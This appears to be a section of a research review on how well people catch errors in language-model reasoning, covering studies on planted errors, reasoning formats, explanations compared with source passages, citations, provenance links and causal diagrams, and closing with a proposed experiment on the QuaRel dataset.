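Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether people catch them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Planted error | People who reported an error |
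|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

A confident tone, with words like "definitely" and "obvious", reduced people's odds of reporting an error by about 39%. People who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report one. Park and colleagues chose moral questions partly because readers can't look up the right answer, which makes them a hard test. People could report errors more often on questions about friction.

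The low detection rate for missing steps matters most here because hybrids can also leave things out, as Phi-4 did when it omitted a step in the snowboarding question.

Two other experiments on how the layout of reasoning affects error detection appear to disagree. In one, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school math problems. Students who saw the solutions as graphs, with values as nodes and calculations as arrows, judged 85.6% of them correctly, compared with 73.5% for students who read plain text. The graph group also found the wrong step more often (85.2% against 66.1%).

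Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, however, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group. The figures for finding the wrong step are more informative. The graph also came with colored variables, a summary of the problem, and buttons for moving through the steps. Students who used two other formats with similar aids, one in text and one in a code-like notation, did almost as well, and the differences between the three formats were not statistically significant. The benefit may have come from these aids rather than the graph.

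In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of organizing GPT-5's reasoning in a study with 50 participants. The table shows four of the six.

| Format | Found the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Chosen as favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
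| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The format that most people preferred was among the worst for finding errors, but the samples are small. The percentages fit counts such as 21 of 22 errors found and 2 false alarms out of 26, so the formats' false alarm counts differ by about three responses.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if people catch more errors when they can check one short step at a time. The graph in the first experiment separated the steps and kept the numbers from the problem in view. The plans and templates in the second added material that readers had to understand before they reached the step with the error. A five-line derivation lets readers check one short step at a time, but they also have to learn notation such as qrel(distance, higher, world1). Neither experiment used logical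 notation, so neither measured how much harder it makes finding errors.

### Explanations and source text

People can also be worse at finding errors with an explanation than with the source alone. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked facts that a language model had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

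The paper gives each group's overall accuracy $C$ and the share of answers it accepted, $A$. These determine the share of errors that the group caught:

$$\text{errors caught} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C - A}{0.3}\right)$$

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
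| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, but people who read the explanations accepted nearly every correct answer and missed more than half of the errors. They also answered quickly. The experimenters had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that gave arguments for both sides might do less harm. But a chatbot's explanation of its own answer usually supports that answer too.

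The three paragraphs worked well because they let people compare the answer with the source's words. This supports the earlier suggestion that a translator such as Phi-4 should quote the words on which it bases each input.

This benefit depends on people looking at the steps. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, while their satisfaction stayed high. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations increased people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A record of the steps can therefore do harm if nobody opens it, because having it there reassures people.

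Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, show the steps behind a chatbot's claim next to the claim itself. When a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's visitors abandoned their carts, a user can point at the number and see which visitors the program counted and what it subtracted. In one experiment, 90 people rated ten such claims, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

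| What people saw | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The system had already marked the wrong claims and faulty steps in red, so the large apparent benefit of the linked steps mainly shows that people believe such marks. An auditor usually has no marks, so the result for the code is more relevant. Nothing in the code pointed to the errors, and about half the group that saw it had little or no programming experience. The group still trusted the wrong claims much less than people who saw no explanation, but on average they were undecided and did not reject the claims.

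### Causal diagrams

Research on causal diagrams is the closest to QuaRel's signed links, but it tests whether people can use a causal model, not whether they can find mistakes in one. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new college student could avoid gaining weight. Some saw a diagram of causes with a plus or minus sign on each arrow, some read the same information as text, and the rest saw neither. The share who chose the best answer, a healthy diet, was 80.1% with the diagram, 82.7% with the text, and 88.8% with neither.

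A second experiment, on managing diabetes, suggests why. Causal information helped people with no experience of the disease but made those with experience do worse. *Causal information changes how we reason* reports that people interpret such diagrams through what they already believe. One participant found a diagram accurate but too simple, partly because they thought diet affects weight more than exercise does, which a plus or minus sign can't express. Most people have experience with rolling and sliding things, so a diagram of friction may help them less than a diagram of an unfamiliar mechanism would.

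No published experiment appears to have tested whether people find more errors with an explicit causal model or with a language model's own explanation. In the nearest study, *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 240 people saw the same causal graphs with either a direct description or a story, then answered questions about cause and effect. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two formats in the main analysis. Both texts came from the causal model and had passed checks against it, so neither could contain the unfaithful reasoning that a language model might write on its own.

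Another 24 people could switch between the graph, the description and the story. They usually started with the graph and the numbers, and turned to the text when the direction of a link was unclear, a mechanism was unfamiliar, or several paths competed. They then checked their conclusions against another format. An inspector might likewise want both a derivation and a plain English paragraph, as long as the paragraph comes from the derivation.

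A direct comparison would be fairly cheap to run on QuaRel. One group would see derivations and another would see a language model's reasoning. Both would contain the same planted faults, such as a swapped world, a reversed link or a dropped fact. At least half the records would have to be correct, so people couldn't score well by rejecting everything. The questions would also have to be harder than the one about Alan's car, or most people would find the errors by working out the answers themselves.
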